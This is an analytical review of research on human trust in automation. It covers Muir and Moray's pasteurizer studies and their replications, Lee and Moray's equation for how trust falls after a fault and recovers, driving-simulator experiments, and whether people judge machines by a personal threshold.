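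But with only six operators, the order could easily be due to chance. Suppose the correlation between faith and trust in a group of six is 0.8. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.98, so faith could be a nearly perfect predictor of trust or no predictor at all. Another component with a correlation of 0.6 in the same group might well predict trust better in a larger one.

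Chance could also produce an orderly sequence fairly often. If the three components predicted trust equally well and chance decided which predicted it best at each of the three points, there would be 27 equally likely sequences. In six of them, or 22 per cent, each component would be the best predictor once, and the result would look like a process of development.

Muir and Moray left the reversal out of their abstract, so they do not seem to have considered it a main result. But other researchers have cited it widely, and it became the standard view of how trust in machines develops.

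### How much people trust and what predicts it

The abstract of *Trust in automation. Part II* reports that operators' trust "changed very little with experience, with a few notable exceptions". This is compatible with the reversal, because how much operators trust the pump can stay much the same while the component that best predicts their trust changes.

The following invented example has three operators whose trust is always the average of two ratings, predictability and faith.

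| Operator | Week 1: predictability | Week 1: faith | Week 1: trust | Week 10: predictability | Week 10: faith | Week 10: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 45 | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 65 | 80 | 70 | 75 |

In week 1, the operators have all seen the same few runs and agree about how predictable the pump is, but they differ in their hopes for its future, so all the differences in their trust come from faith. By week 10, they agree about its future but disagree about how predictable it is, perhaps because only some of them have noticed a wobble. All the differences in their trust now come from predictability.

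In a regression, faith would predict trust perfectly in week 1 and predictability would do so in week 10, as in Muir and Moray's reversal. But the operators formed their trust in the same way throughout. In week 1, predictability contributed more than faith to the trust of A and B, but it could not predict who trusted the pump more because everyone rated the pump equally predictable. Neither regression would show that everyone's trust rose by ten points between the two weeks.

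A change in which component best predicts trust is therefore poor evidence that trust grew out of faith. Trust could also have influenced faith. After a single training session, operators had hardly any evidence about how the pump would cope with new situations, so they may have rated their faith in it from a general impression. Those who already trusted the pump would then have reported more faith, and faith would have predicted trust because it resulted from trust.

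To show that trust grows out of faith, a researcher would have to follow the same operators over time and check whether, among those who begin with equal trust, the ones with more faith come to trust the pump more. Better still, the researcher could run an experiment by telling half the operators that the pump had worked well with other liquids at other dairies, checking that this raised their faith, and seeing whether their trust rose too.

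### The pasteurizer replications

*Revisiting Trust in Machines*, a 2018 conference paper, described a plan to repeat the experiment on a reprogrammed plant. The researchers took the reversed order as their hypothesis, expecting faith to govern trust early on, followed by dependability and then predictability.

The results from Lee's first group, the 12 male students, did not support this. Lee collected ratings at the three points used before and added a fourth, immediately after the operators first ran the pump in automatic mode. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at all four. After the first automatic run, it accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in trust between operators, compared with 45 per cent for faith and 42 per cent for predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports that dependability "consistently governed trust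 throughout the interaction".

Lee's engineering group was closer in background to Muir's operators. If technical training had led those operators to start from faith, these students should have too. Dependability best predicted their trust too, except after the last training session, when faith did.

The table gives the Bayes factors for both groups. Each factor is the likelihood of the trust ratings if they follow that component, divided by their likelihood if they don't. A factor near 1 means the component doesn't help predict trust.

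| Group and point | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, first automatic run | 1.8 | 182 | 1.9 |
| First group, first training session | 18.5 | 32.7 | 2.9 |
| First group, last training session | 1.2 | 13.7 | 0.6 |
| First group, fault-free plant | 8.0 | 169 | 2.5 |
| Engineering group, first automatic run | 11.4 | 64.8 | 4.9 |
| Engineering group, first training session | 1.2 | 65.2 | 2.1 |
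| Engineering group, last training session | 44.6 | 8.3 | 50.1 |
| Engineering group, fault-free plant | 8.6 | 273 | 1.4 |

The ratio of two figures in the same row shows how strongly the ratings favour one component over the other. After the first automatic run, the first group's ratings favour dependability over faith by nearly 100 to 1. Faith should have been strongest at this point under the reversed order, so this ratio is the clearest evidence in the table against that order.

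Some of the other results are much closer. After the first training session, the first group's ratings favour dependability over predictability by less than 2 to 1. In the engineering group's exception, the ratings after the last training session favour faith over predictability by only 1.1 to 1. Dependability was clearly behind at that point, but the data are too close to show whether faith or predictability was ahead.

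Lee suggests that faith began to predict trust because the students by then understood the whole plant. They had reported when they felt they understood the pump and, later, the heater. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at the first point (a Bayes factor of 900, against 2.5 for faith), and faith was the best at the second (105, against 5.3 for dependability). This is a little like the order Muir originally predicted, with faith after dependability, but by the time the students had finished the fault-free plant, faith was again almost no help in predicting their trust.

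The publications on these experiments overlap, so counting each one separately would overstate the evidence. The article by Lee and colleagues matches the first study in Lee's thesis in procedure and results, and the 2018 paper appears to be the plan for it. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports two further experiments, the second with engineering students. The second is probably the one with Lee's engineering group, because Lee's account of that group's results refers to a manuscript by Long and colleagues that was then under review. The findings also match, since Long and colleagues found that dependability was the best predictor at first, "building later to predictability and faith", and those were the two leading components after the engineering group's last training session.

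The first experiment by Long and colleagues seems to be new. Lee's thesis mentions a separate replication in the United States, with the same questionnaire and program, in which dependability again predicted trust. If that replication is the same experiment, the replications come from three groups of pasteurizer operators. Lee's thesis adds a group of drivers.

| Participants | Reported by | Best predictor of trust |
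|---|---|---|
| 12 male students in Japan | Lee; Lee and colleagues | Dependability throughout |
| Operators probably in the United States | Long and colleagues, first experiment | Dependability at first, then predictability and faith |
| 12 engineering students in Japan | Lee; probably Long and colleagues, second experiment | Dependability, except after the last training session |
| 56 drivers in Japan | Lee | Dependability, with one exception |

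An online atlas of replications lists one attempt, by Lee and colleagues, to repeat *Trust in automation. Part II*, and records it as "failed". The order of the components did not replicate, but the association between faith and early trust did. When planning the first study, Lee calculated that ten operators would give at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting the original association, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.75 or more. In Lee's first group, faith accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in trust after the first training session, a correlation of about 0.83. Operators with more faith in the pump trusted it more early on, as in the original, but dependability was even more closely associated with trust.

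### Drivers in a simulator

Lee also tested the components in a driving simulator. The 56 participants, aged 19 to 75, used a car that steered itself, held a speed of up to 80 kilometres an hour, overtook slow vehicles and made room for merging ones. They had to be ready to take over, so this was supervisory control. All had driving licences, but none had taken part in any activity with automated driving before.

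All the drivers learned that the system would sometimes stop driving and they would have to take control. Half of them also learned what the warning would look like and what could cause it, such as heavy fog or a broken sensor. They had a practice drive and then four more. On the third, the system gave five seconds' notice on a bend and switched off because of either sudden fog or a malfunction. Drivers rated the car after reading the instructions, after the practice and after each of the four drives.

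The level of trust rose with experience. After the instructions, 28 of the 56 participants said they trusted the car, and after the last drive 46 did. Average trust dipped after the third drive, though not significantly, and then rose from about 62 to 68 out of 100 after the faultless fourth drive.

Two groups of drivers each gave six sets of ratings, and dependability was the best predictor of trust in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was the less informed group after the practice drive, when faith accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in trust and dependability for 76 per cent. Among the better informed drivers after the same drive, dependability led by only 62 per cent to 61. The drivers' trust grew while its best predictor mostly stayed the same, whereas the trust of Muir and Moray's operators changed little while its best predictor changed twice.

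Predictability was the weakest predictor in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was the better informed group after the last drive, where predictability accounted for 69 per cent of the variation and faith for 64. Lee takes this as a sign that information and experience can make predictability more important, which resembles the end of Muir and Moray's sequence. But the experiment lasted only about 40 minutes, so it provides little evidence of how trust develops over weeks.

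The results for smaller groups show how much these figures depend on who is in the group. Among the better informed drivers, predictability accounted for 5 per cent of the variation in trust after the third drive in the 14 who had encountered fog, and 90 per cent in the 14 who had encountered a malfunction. The kind of failure probably doesn't explain this difference, because the figures for the less informed drivers were 61 per cent with fog and 53 per cent with a malfunction. In the better informed malfunction group, dependability and faith also accounted for 96 and 94 per cent of the variation. A group will produce figures like these if some members rate everything high and others rate everything low, whatever their trust depends on.

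Lee's thesis lists the same question for dependability and faith: how far one can count on the driving automation to do its job. This is probably an error in the thesis, since the drivers answered in Japanese and gave the two items different ratings. If the drivers did read the same question twice, the study's comparison of dependability and faith is meaningless.

### Explaining the conflict

Chance could explain the original order, but it is a poor explanation for the later results. Dependability was the best initial predictor in all four groups, although the groups were small and several of the individual comparisons were close. If the three components predicted trust equally well, this would happen only about one time in 81.

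The components are also hard to tell apart. Muir and Moray acknowledged that their operators' ratings were strongly correlated, and Lee checked for this with the variance inflation factor, which exceeds the usual limit of 10 when the other ratings account for more than 90 per cent of the variation in a given rating. In Lee's first group, predictability and dependability exceeded the limit after the first training session and again after the fault-free plant, but no rating in the engineering group did.

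Such strong correlations matter because both Muir and Moray and Lee used stepwise regression, which first selects the rating that best predicts trust, then adds another only if it improves the prediction enough. When two ratings are nearly the same, the second adds almost nothing, so the procedure drops it even if it would have predicted trust nearly as well by itself. If one operator had marked a line a few millimetres further along, the procedure might have kept the other rating instead.

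In Lee's follow-up analysis, a model without dependability, using only predictability and faith, accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in the first group's trust after the first training session. Dependability alone accounted for 80 per cent. The same ratings could therefore support the view that early trust depends on dependability or the view that it depends on the other two. (Lee's table gives 92 per cent for dependability at this point, not 80, which would put it back ahead.) After the fault-free plant, dependability alone accounted for 89 per cent and the other two together for 76.

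Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, examined whether researchers' trust scales measure the same thing. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether people's answers fit a structure specified in advance. The multilevel version separates differences between people from changes in the same person's answers. This matters for the order of the components because Muir's prediction is about how one person's trust changes, while the regressions on the pasteurizer ratings compare different people at a single moment.

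The wording of the questions may explain why dependability predicted trust so well. In everyday speech, asking how far you can count on a pump to do its job is almost the same as asking how far you trust it. In a passage that Lee quotes, Rempel and colleagues wrote that dependability probably captures the more common understanding of trust. The drivers' first ratings also fit this explanation, because dependability was already the best predictor when they had read the instructions but not yet seen the car do anything. They could not have inferred the car's disposition from its behaviour, and may have given similar answers because the questions were similar.

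However, Muir and Moray's operators answered English versions of the same questions, and for them faith came first, which the overlap in wording can't explain. Most likely, the wording generally favors dependability, but this group of only six operators happened not to show the effect.

Lee considers whether culture is responsible, since the original operators were in Canada and most of the later ones in Japan. The thesis cites a 1994 comparison by Yamagishi and Yamagishi, who found that Japanese people trusted others less than Americans did and that their trust depended more on networks of committed relationships. But a difference in how much people trust doesn't imply that a different component would predict their trust in a pump. The American replication is stronger evidence against the cultural explanation, because dependability predicted trust there too.

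Lee's preferred explanation is that people have become more familiar with automation. Muir's operators worked with the plant in the 1980s, when few people outside specialist jobs used automated machines, whereas Lee's students had grown up with them. As evidence, Lee points out that the first group used the automatic mode far more than the original operators did. But the engineering group used it only about a quarter of the time, and dependability was still the best predictor of their trust at three of the four points.

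It is also unclear why familiarity should favour dependability. People who have used many reliable machines might assume that the next one will work too, which would make faith more important at the start. The researchers had predicted in 2018 that faith would come first for lay users, and they proposed the familiarity explanation only after finding that it didn't.

Lee's driving study had the data for a better test. Its 20 drivers who were not students were 49 years old on average, so many of them had been young adults in the 1980s. If growing up with automation makes the difference, faith should have been the better predictor of trust for them and dependability for the students. Lee found that the older group trusted the car more, but did not report separate regressions for the two groups.

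Which component comes first may also depend on what operators stand to lose. In Lee's simulated dairy, a mistake wasted no real milk and cost the operator no bonus. Lee contrasts this with 2018 research by Balfe and colleagues, which found that predictability was among the important factors in professional rail operators' trust in a system that sets routes for trains. These operators were responsible for real trains and could not ignore small errors, so they had good reason to care whether they could predict what the system would do.

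## How trust falls after a fault and returns

In Muir's model, trust changes from one encounter with a machine to the next. Each encounter gives operators new evidence to revise their expectations, which affect whether they use the machine next time. Muir claimed that early failures are especially harmful and that distrust is hard to undo.

The claim about early failures fits Muir's account of how trust grows. A new operator has seen the machine work only a few times, so one fault is a large share of the evidence. An operator who already considers the machine dependable can treat the same fault as an exception.

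Suppose an operator judges a pump by the share of its runs that went well. A single fault on the second run lowers the pump's record to 50 per cent, while a single fault on the fiftieth lowers it only to 98 per cent. After 50 runs, the record is 98 per cent in both cases. On this simple account, an early fault lowers trust further than a late one, but it does lasting harm only if something keeps the operator from seeing the good runs that follow.

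### Why distrust can outlast the fault

Lee and See noted that an operator who distrusts an automatic controller and switches it off can no longer see whether it works.

Suppose a controller fails on two of its first four runs, then a mechanic repairs it and it never fails again. An operator who uses it for all of the next 16 runs will have seen it succeed in 18 runs out of 20, or 90 per cent. One who uses it only every fourth run over the same period will have seen it succeed in six runs out of eight, or 75 per cent. One who stops using it will still remember it as working half the time, even though it no longer fails.

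Too much trust is easier to correct than too little, because an operator who overrates a controller keeps using it and, if they still check the display, may see it fail.

Distrust lasts in this way only if using the machine is the sole source of evidence about it. An operator can also learn that a controller has improved by watching a colleague use it, or from a display of what the controller would have done. Muir and Moray's plant was poorly suited to testing for this effect, because operators also saw in manual mode whether the pump's control was faulty.

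People may also be slower to return to a machine than to leave it. Victor Riley, who studied pilots' use of automation, suggested that a pilot who can do the task by hand will switch the automation off quickly when it fails and back on more slowly when it recovers. Raeth and Reising (1998) report this suggestion in *Building the LEM2∗R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* and add that Riley's experiments support it.

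### Lee and Moray's equation

The best-known measurements of trust around a fault come from John Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment. Operators ran a simulated pasteurizer and could set each of its two pumps and its heater to automatic or manual. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that the operators completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. A pump stopped responding accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump was reliable and fell steeply after the faults.

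Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings. Raeth and Reising reproduce it, and with its coefficients multiplied out it is:

*T*(*t*) = 0.570 *T*(*t* − 1) + 0.062 *P*(*t*) − 0.013 *P*(*t* − 1) − 0.740 *F*(*t*) + 0.296 *F*(*t* − 1)

- *T* is trust, from 1 to 10.
- *P* is performance, the percentage of the best possible result that the operator and the automation achieve together.
- *F* is the size of the fault. Lee and Moray coded an average error of 15 per cent as 1, 20 per cent as 2, 30 per cent as 3 and 35 per cent as 4. Without a fault, *F* is 0.
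- *t* is the current trial, which lasts six minutes, and *t* − 1 is the trial before it.

Under the first term, 57 per cent of an operator's previous trust carries over to the next trial. Good performance adds to this trust, and a fault subtracts 0.74 points for each step in the code.

The last term has a plus sign because it corrects the first term, not because a fault on the previous trial raises trust now. A fault of size 1 lowers the trust rating on that trial by 0.74 points, and 57 per cent of that loss, or 0.42 points, would carry over to the next. Adding back 0.296 leaves a loss of only 0.13 points.

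Take an operator whose plant runs steadily at 70 per cent performance. The equation settles at a trust of 7.97. Now suppose a pump has a 35 per cent fault for one trial, and performance drops to 50 per cent for that trial only. Trust becomes:

0.570 × 7.97 + 0.062 × 50 − 0.013 × 70 − 0.740 × 4 ≈ 3.8

On the next trial the pump works again, and trust becomes:

0.570 × 3.77 + 0.062 × 70 − 0.013 × 50 + 0.296 × 4 ≈ 7.0

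| Trial | Fault code | Performance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0 | 70% | 8.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 50% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 70% | 7.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 70% | 7.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 70% | 7.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 70% | 7.8 |

After a fault, the operator immediately loses more than half their trust, then regains about three quarters of the loss on the next trial. The remaining gap shrinks by 43 per cent on each later trial.

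If the 35 per cent fault continues but the operator keeps performance at 70 per cent, trust falls to 5.0, then 4.5, then 4.2, and settles near 3.8. In the equation, trust can rise during a constant fault only if performance improves. Jieun Lee reports that operators in the experiment rebuilt some trust while a fault continued, though not to its earlier level. Their performance may have improved as they learned to compensate for the pump.

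The equation includes only one earlier trial. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding more did not improve its fit, and the *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* conclude from this work that only the one or two most recent experiences matter. But an older fault still has some effect because it lowered the trust that carries over, which is why John Lee could report in his 1992 thesis that the effects of faults were spread over several trials. In the table, the fault still lowers the operator's trust by 0.2 points four trials later.

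The equation describes one plant and shouldn't be taken too literally. It has no upper limit, so a plant that ran steadily at 95 per cent would produce a trust of almost 11 on a ten-point scale. The fault codes also make the step from 15 to 20 per cent count as much as the step from 20 to 30.

The equation includes neither of Muir's claims. In it, a fault lowers trust by the same amount on trial 2 as on trial 50, and trust recovers at the same rate whether or not the operator uses the automatic controller. Their absence is not evidence against them. No fault occurred before trial 26, when operators had already run the plant for at least two and a half hours, so the experiment could not show whether early faults lower trust more than later ones.

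### Human partners

Muir took her model from research on trust between people, so it matters whether trust in a human partner falls and returns in the same way as trust in automation. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) compared the two in *The dynamics of trust*, using two simulated process-control experiments. Participants ran a plant and could hand over some of its subsystems, either to automation or to another operator.

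According to the *Guidelines*, faults in the automation reduced trust sharply, and later fault-free running restored it. Participants' confidence in their own control followed a similar course. The researchers thought the abrupt fall in trust was reasonable in an industrial plant, and noted that it could be essential in an emergency, such as a fault in a flight deck's automation.

The relationship between trust and handing over tasks followed the same pattern for human and automated partners, but it was weaker for human partners. This supports Muir's decision to borrow from theories of trust between people, at least for the general pattern.

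In the second experiment, when participants had a human partner, their decisions also depended on how trustworthy they thought the partner would consider them. This made no difference with automation. Muir's model leaves out this distinction. Someone might keep a task because a colleague would think less of them for passing it on, but they would have no such worry about a pump controller.

### Automated driving

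Kraus and colleagues (2019) tracked trust in a self-driving car in two driving-simulator experiments. The car drove on a motorway and overtook slower vehicles while the participant played a game on a tablet. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 before the drive and after each of several manoeuvres.

In the first experiment, 31 people drove the same route, and the car malfunctioned about halfway along it for 16 of them. It gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. The participant then drove by hand until the automation was available again. Average trust in this group fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then recovered to 5.74 after the next automated manoeuvre. By the end of the main drive, it was 5.99, compared with 5.72 in the group that had no malfunction.

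The second experiment had 47 participants in four groups. Some learned beforehand what could cause a malfunction and experienced one in practice, while others learned only that the car had a safe mode.

| Group | Before the malfunction | Just after | After the next manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second experiment, not informed | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second experiment, informed | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

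The uninformed group's trust fell and recovered as before. The informed group's trust hardly changed, presumably because they already expected the car to malfunction in that way.

A change in the questionnaire could have exaggerated the fall, because participants answered seven questions about trust just after the malfunction but only five at the measurements before and after it. In the first experiment, trust also fell at that point in the group without a malfunction, but only by 0.11 points, compared with 0.63 in the group with one. The change therefore explains little of the fall.

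The evidence that trust recovers fully after a malfunction is limited. Kraus and colleagues found no significant difference in final trust between people who had experienced a malfunction and people who had not, and concluded that the malfunction had no long-term effect. But the two uninformed groups in the second experiment had only 11 and 13 members. Their final trust averaged 5.96 with a malfunction and 6.22 without. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 0.9 points to a gain of 0.4, so the data are compatible with a lasting loss about twice the original drop of 0.47.

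Trust also fell when the car reached its limits and asked the driver to take over. After the first request, trust dipped and then recovered. After the second, at the end of the drive, trust was still falling at the last measurement, even though participants had driven another stretch in automatic mode. They may have taken the second request as a sign that the first was not an exception, or the experiment may have ended too soon for trust to return. The last measurement also used the longer questionnaire.

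These experiments come closer than Lee and Moray's to testing Muir's claim about early failures. All participants in the first experiment had a mild malfunction in their practice drive, and their average trust still rose from 4.59 before practice to 4.96 after it. In the second experiment, only the informed groups had a malfunction in practice, and their trust before the main drive was not significantly lower than the other groups' (5.19 against 5.33). So an early failure need not reduce trust much when it is harmless and someone has explained it. Muir's claim may still hold for an early failure that surprises a new user.

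The experiments are a weaker test of Muir's claim that distrust persists, because the procedure put participants back in the automated car after the malfunction. They saw it drive well again whether or not they would have chosen to use it. Someone whose own car malfunctioned this way might never have switched the automation back on.

### Single failures and slow improvement

Researchers often report that trust is lost faster than it is gained. Yang and colleagues tested this on 75 adults, who studied 150 pictures and then had to say, in 40 trials, which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, participants made a choice, saw the recommendation of an image-recognition algorithm that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right. They then rated their trust in the algorithm. A failure by the algorithm changed trust more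 than a success did.

Even an unbiased person would lose more trust after a wrong answer than they gain after a correct one, although Yang and colleagues call this difference negativity bias. Suppose someone believes that an aid is right 90 per cent of the time and adjusts that estimate after each answer by a fixed fraction of the gap between the estimate and the result. A correct answer (100 per cent) is 10 points above the estimate and a wrong one (0 per cent) is 90 points below it, so the wrong answer should move the estimate nine times as far. For an aid believed to be right 70 per cent of the time, the ratio is 2.3. To show that people overreact to failures, a researcher has to find a ratio larger than the one calculated this way.

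Two other results are harder to explain by participants learning how accurate the aid was. A wrong recommendation reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong, and a correct one increased trust more when the participant's own first choice had been wrong. Participants seem to have judged the aid partly by how much it helped them. This is a small difficulty for Muir's view that trust follows perceived competence, because the aid was equally competent in either case.

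Participants saw a recommendation in all 40 trials, even if they ignored it. So, as in the driving experiments, people who lost trust still received new evidence.

To test whether early failures are worse, a researcher has to give one group a fault early and another group the same fault late. Manzey and colleagues came close to this test in 2012 with a simulated task in which people had about 20 good experiences of an automated aid and one or two bad ones. Yang and colleagues report that trust fell sharply after the failures, and Lee cites the study as evidence that an early error reduces both trust and use. An early error undoubtedly does harm, but Muir claims that it does more harm than a late one.

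The strongest support for Muir comes from experiments with machines that improve gradually. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people identify the dominant colour in a display with help from automation whose reliability changed over time. When reliability decreased, trust started high and fell. But trust also fell in a group whose automation started at 50 per cent reliability and improved. In a second experiment, the automation started at 70 per cent, and trust rose as it improved. The researchers concluded that trust is hard to recover once someone has used a machine with low reliability.

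This result does not fit a model in which trust depends mainly on recent performance, as in Lee and Moray's equation, because trust would then fall at first and rise as the machine improved. But it could occur even if people gave early errors no extra weight. Suppose someone expects an aid to be right 85 per cent of the time and gives that belief the weight of 100 observed decisions. The aid then makes 100 decisions at 50 per cent accuracy, followed by 100 each at 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent. If the person weighs all the evidence equally, their estimate ends at 72.5 per cent, lower than where it started, although the aid is now better than they first expected.

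The two explanations need different tests. A person who averages the aid's whole record will trust it again after seeing enough good decisions, and will do so sooner if told that the old record belongs to an earlier version. A person who has decided that the aid is bad may have stopped looking at its decisions.

### Which part of trust falls

All these experiments track the overall level of trust, but Muir's model also divides trust into components, and changes in different components could produce the same fall and recovery. After a pump fault, one operator might find the pump's individual acts less predictable but still consider it a good pump. Another might decide it is a bad pump, then change their mind after a few good runs. A third might trust it as much as before with milk but lose faith that it will handle cream. If all three rated their overall trust the same, Lee and Moray's equation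 would describe them equally well.

Kraus and colleagues asked about some of these beliefs. In their first experiment, trust measured just after the malfunction correlated at 0.59 with perceived reliability, 0.47 with predictability and 0.45 with competence. With 31 people, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The correlations also do not show which belief fell when the car stopped, because they compare different people, and nearly half of the participants had not had the malfunction.

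A direct test would have operators rate predictability, dependability and faith just before a fault, just after it and again several runs later. Under Muir's definitions, a brief fault should lower ratings of predictability more than ratings of dependability.

The closest test to this suggests the opposite, since faults in Lee and Moray's plant mainly affected ratings of process, which roughly corresponds to dependability. The operators apparently took a fault as a sign that something was wrong with how the machine worked, rather than as one bad run.

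## Whether people judge by a personal threshold

Muir's criterion of competence is a personal threshold. Three other accounts explain why people accept or reject machines without assuming such a threshold. In the first, trust rises and falls by degrees, so there is no level at which a machine becomes untrustworthy. In the second, people compare the machine with themselves and accept it if it does the job better. In the third, people demand more of a machine when its mistakes would have worse consequences.

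All four accounts predict that operators will use a nearly perfect pump and stop using a very bad one, so a researcher has to vary one factor at a time to tell the accounts apart.

| Account | The machine slowly gets worse | The operator gets better by hand | The machine's errors become costlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal criterion | The verdict flips at a level that differs from person to person | No change | No change |
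| Trust by degrees | Trust falls smoothly | No change | No change |
| Comparison with oneself | The verdict flips when the machine becomes worse than the operator | The operator demands more | No change |
| Stakes | The verdict flips at a level set by the cost of errors | No change | The operator demands more |

The table treats the criterion as a fixed trait. Muir thought designers could modify it, but if it varied freely with skill and cost, it would add no predictions to those of the other accounts.

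### Graded trust and yes-or-no decisions

The most detailed evidence on degrees of trust comes from *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2019). Thirty people played inspectors in a factory that makes drinking glasses. They couldn't see the glasses. A warning light came on when an automatic monitor classified a glass as faulty, and the inspectors chose whether to pass the glass or examine it. They then learned whether it was actually faulty and rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7. Each inspector handled 30 glasses with each of seven monitors, whose accuracy ranged from 30 to 90 per cent.

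Within five glasses, the seven monitors ranked in the same order by average trust as by accuracy. Trust then rose for monitors above about 70 per cent accuracy, which Yu and colleagues call a threshold, and fell for those below it. Trust settled by about the 25th glass.

This threshold needn't be a criterion in Muir's sense. Suppose people expect any new monitor to be right 70 per cent of the time and adjust their trust towards the accuracy they observe. Their trust will rise with a 90 per cent monitor and fall with a 50 per cent one, even if nobody requires a minimum accuracy. The dividing line would then reflect what people expected at the start. It is also an average over 30 people, so it can't show whether each person had their own threshold.

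What the inspectors did is more informative. These figures are for the last five glasses with each monitor.

| Trust rating | Decisions that agreed with the light |
|---|---|
| 7 | 98% |
| 6 | 93% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 1 | 47% |

Someone who ignored the light and guessed would agree with it about half the time, so inspectors who rated their trust at 3 or below were, on average, treating the light as worthless. Above that level, use of the light increased gradually with trust. The largest step, 20 points, is between 3 and 4, where the scale passes from distrust to neutral. This is a slight sign of a cut-off, but people with a strict cut-off would have gone straight from guessing to following the light every time.

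The inspectors also had a reason to follow a monitor either always or never. Each correct decision earned a pretend $100 and each wrong one lost $100. If a monitor is right 80 per cent of the time, an inspector who always follows it is also right 80 per cent of the time. An inspector who follows it on a random 80 per cent of glasses and goes against its advice on the rest is right only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Yet when inspectors believed that a monitor was right 71 to 80 per cent of the time, they followed it in only 79 per cent of their last five decisions.

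That result counts against a cut-off, but not decisively, because the figure is an average across people. If 58 per cent of inspectors always followed the light and the other 42 per cent guessed, the average would also be 79 per cent. Yu and colleagues report that individuals showed a similar trend to the group, but they don't report how abruptly each person changed.

Graded ratings of trust are no objection to Muir's criterion, because a person can trust by degrees and still make an all-or-nothing decision. The chance of rain can take any value from 0 to 100 per cent, but a person either takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. According to the *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, Muir and Moray themselves concluded that trust can take many levels between none and total.

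A strict cut-off can produce a smooth pattern of use. Suppose an operator chooses automatic only when they rate the pump at 80 per cent or higher, but their rating varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the rating averages 85 per cent, the operator will choose automatic on about 84 per cent of days. If the average falls to 80, they will choose it on 50 per cent of days, and at 75, on about 16 per cent. A researcher who saw only the pattern of use might conclude that the operator had no cut-off.

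Operators' behaviour can also look all-or-nothing when they have no personal minimum. Lee and See point out that operators learn about a controller mainly by using it, so a small difference in initial trust can lead one operator to use fully automatic control and another to use fully manual control.

The *Guidelines* describe a 1997 study by Moffa and Stokes that seems at first to show a cut-off. Medical staff using a computer system that supported diagnosis doubted it only when discrepancies were large. In Muir's research, by contrast, trust fell along a smooth curve as faults grew.

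But the staff may not have recognized the small discrepancies as errors. Moffa and Stokes suggested that the staff trusted the system highly and deferred to it as an expert. A pump operator can compare the flow with the rate they asked for, but a doctor whose diagnosis differs slightly from an expert's may reasonably conclude that the expert is right. If the staff reasoned this way, the cut-off reflected which errors they noticed rather than how accurate they required the system to be. Small uncorrected errors could still gradually make the system's advice worse without reducing anyone's trust.

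Other researchers have found that trust declines quickly once reliability drops below a certain level. Lee and See list estimates of 90, 70 and 60 per cent from three studies and conclude that no single level leads to distrust. This variation doesn't support a fixed personal criterion, because if the level depended only on the person, groups of similar people should have similar averages whatever machine they used. The studies involved different people as well as different machines, but a range of 30 points suggests that the job matters too.

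### Comparing the machine with oneself

The inspectors in Yu and colleagues' study could not do the job without the light. But most operators can do their task by hand, so they can ask whether the machine would do it better than they would.

Lee and Moray proposed in 1992 that operators choose between automatic and manual control by weighing their trust in the controller against their self-confidence. They tested this in experiments published in 1994 and also reported in John Lee's thesis. Operators of a simulated pasteurizer rated their trust in its three automatic controllers and their self-confidence. They tended to use manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low, and automatic control when their self-confidence was low. A model based on trust, self-confidence and a separate bias for each operator accounted for 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in the use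 of the three controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave a similar result.

These percentages probably overstate the influence of trust and self-confidence. Models of this type also use earlier trials to predict each trial, and operators in these experiments rarely changed a controller's setting, even after a fault. An operator's last choice would therefore have predicted the next one well, whatever the reason for either choice.

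The separate bias for each operator matters for Muir's claim because it is a kind of personal threshold, though it applies to the gap between trust in the machine and self-confidence rather than to the machine's competence alone. Suppose one operator switches to automatic as soon as trust exceeds self-confidence, and another switches only when trust is at least 15 points higher. If both rate their trust at 70 and their self-confidence at 60, the first will choose automatic and the second manual. Lee found that operators' biases matched their general attitudes towards automation.

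Lee and See describe a study of a navigation aid for drivers that is harder to reconcile with a fixed criterion. When the aid made errors, trust and reliance fell more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. If the minimum depended only on the driver, the city should not have mattered. The larger fall in trust is a little surprising, since knowing the streets doesn't make the aid less accurate, but drivers who know a city can recognize a bad route more easily, so they may have noticed more of the errors.

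The dissertation *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* describes a small body of research on automation that people can switch on and off. In that research, the decision to use the automation seemed to depend on trust and self-confidence together, but not on the automation's accuracy or the difficulty of the task. This result fits the comparison account. It fits a personal criterion only if people estimated accuracy poorly, because the criterion applies to what people believe about a machine.

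Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) base *A Framework of Automation Use* on the same comparison. They argue that making an aid more reliable won't increase its use until people think it performs better than they do.

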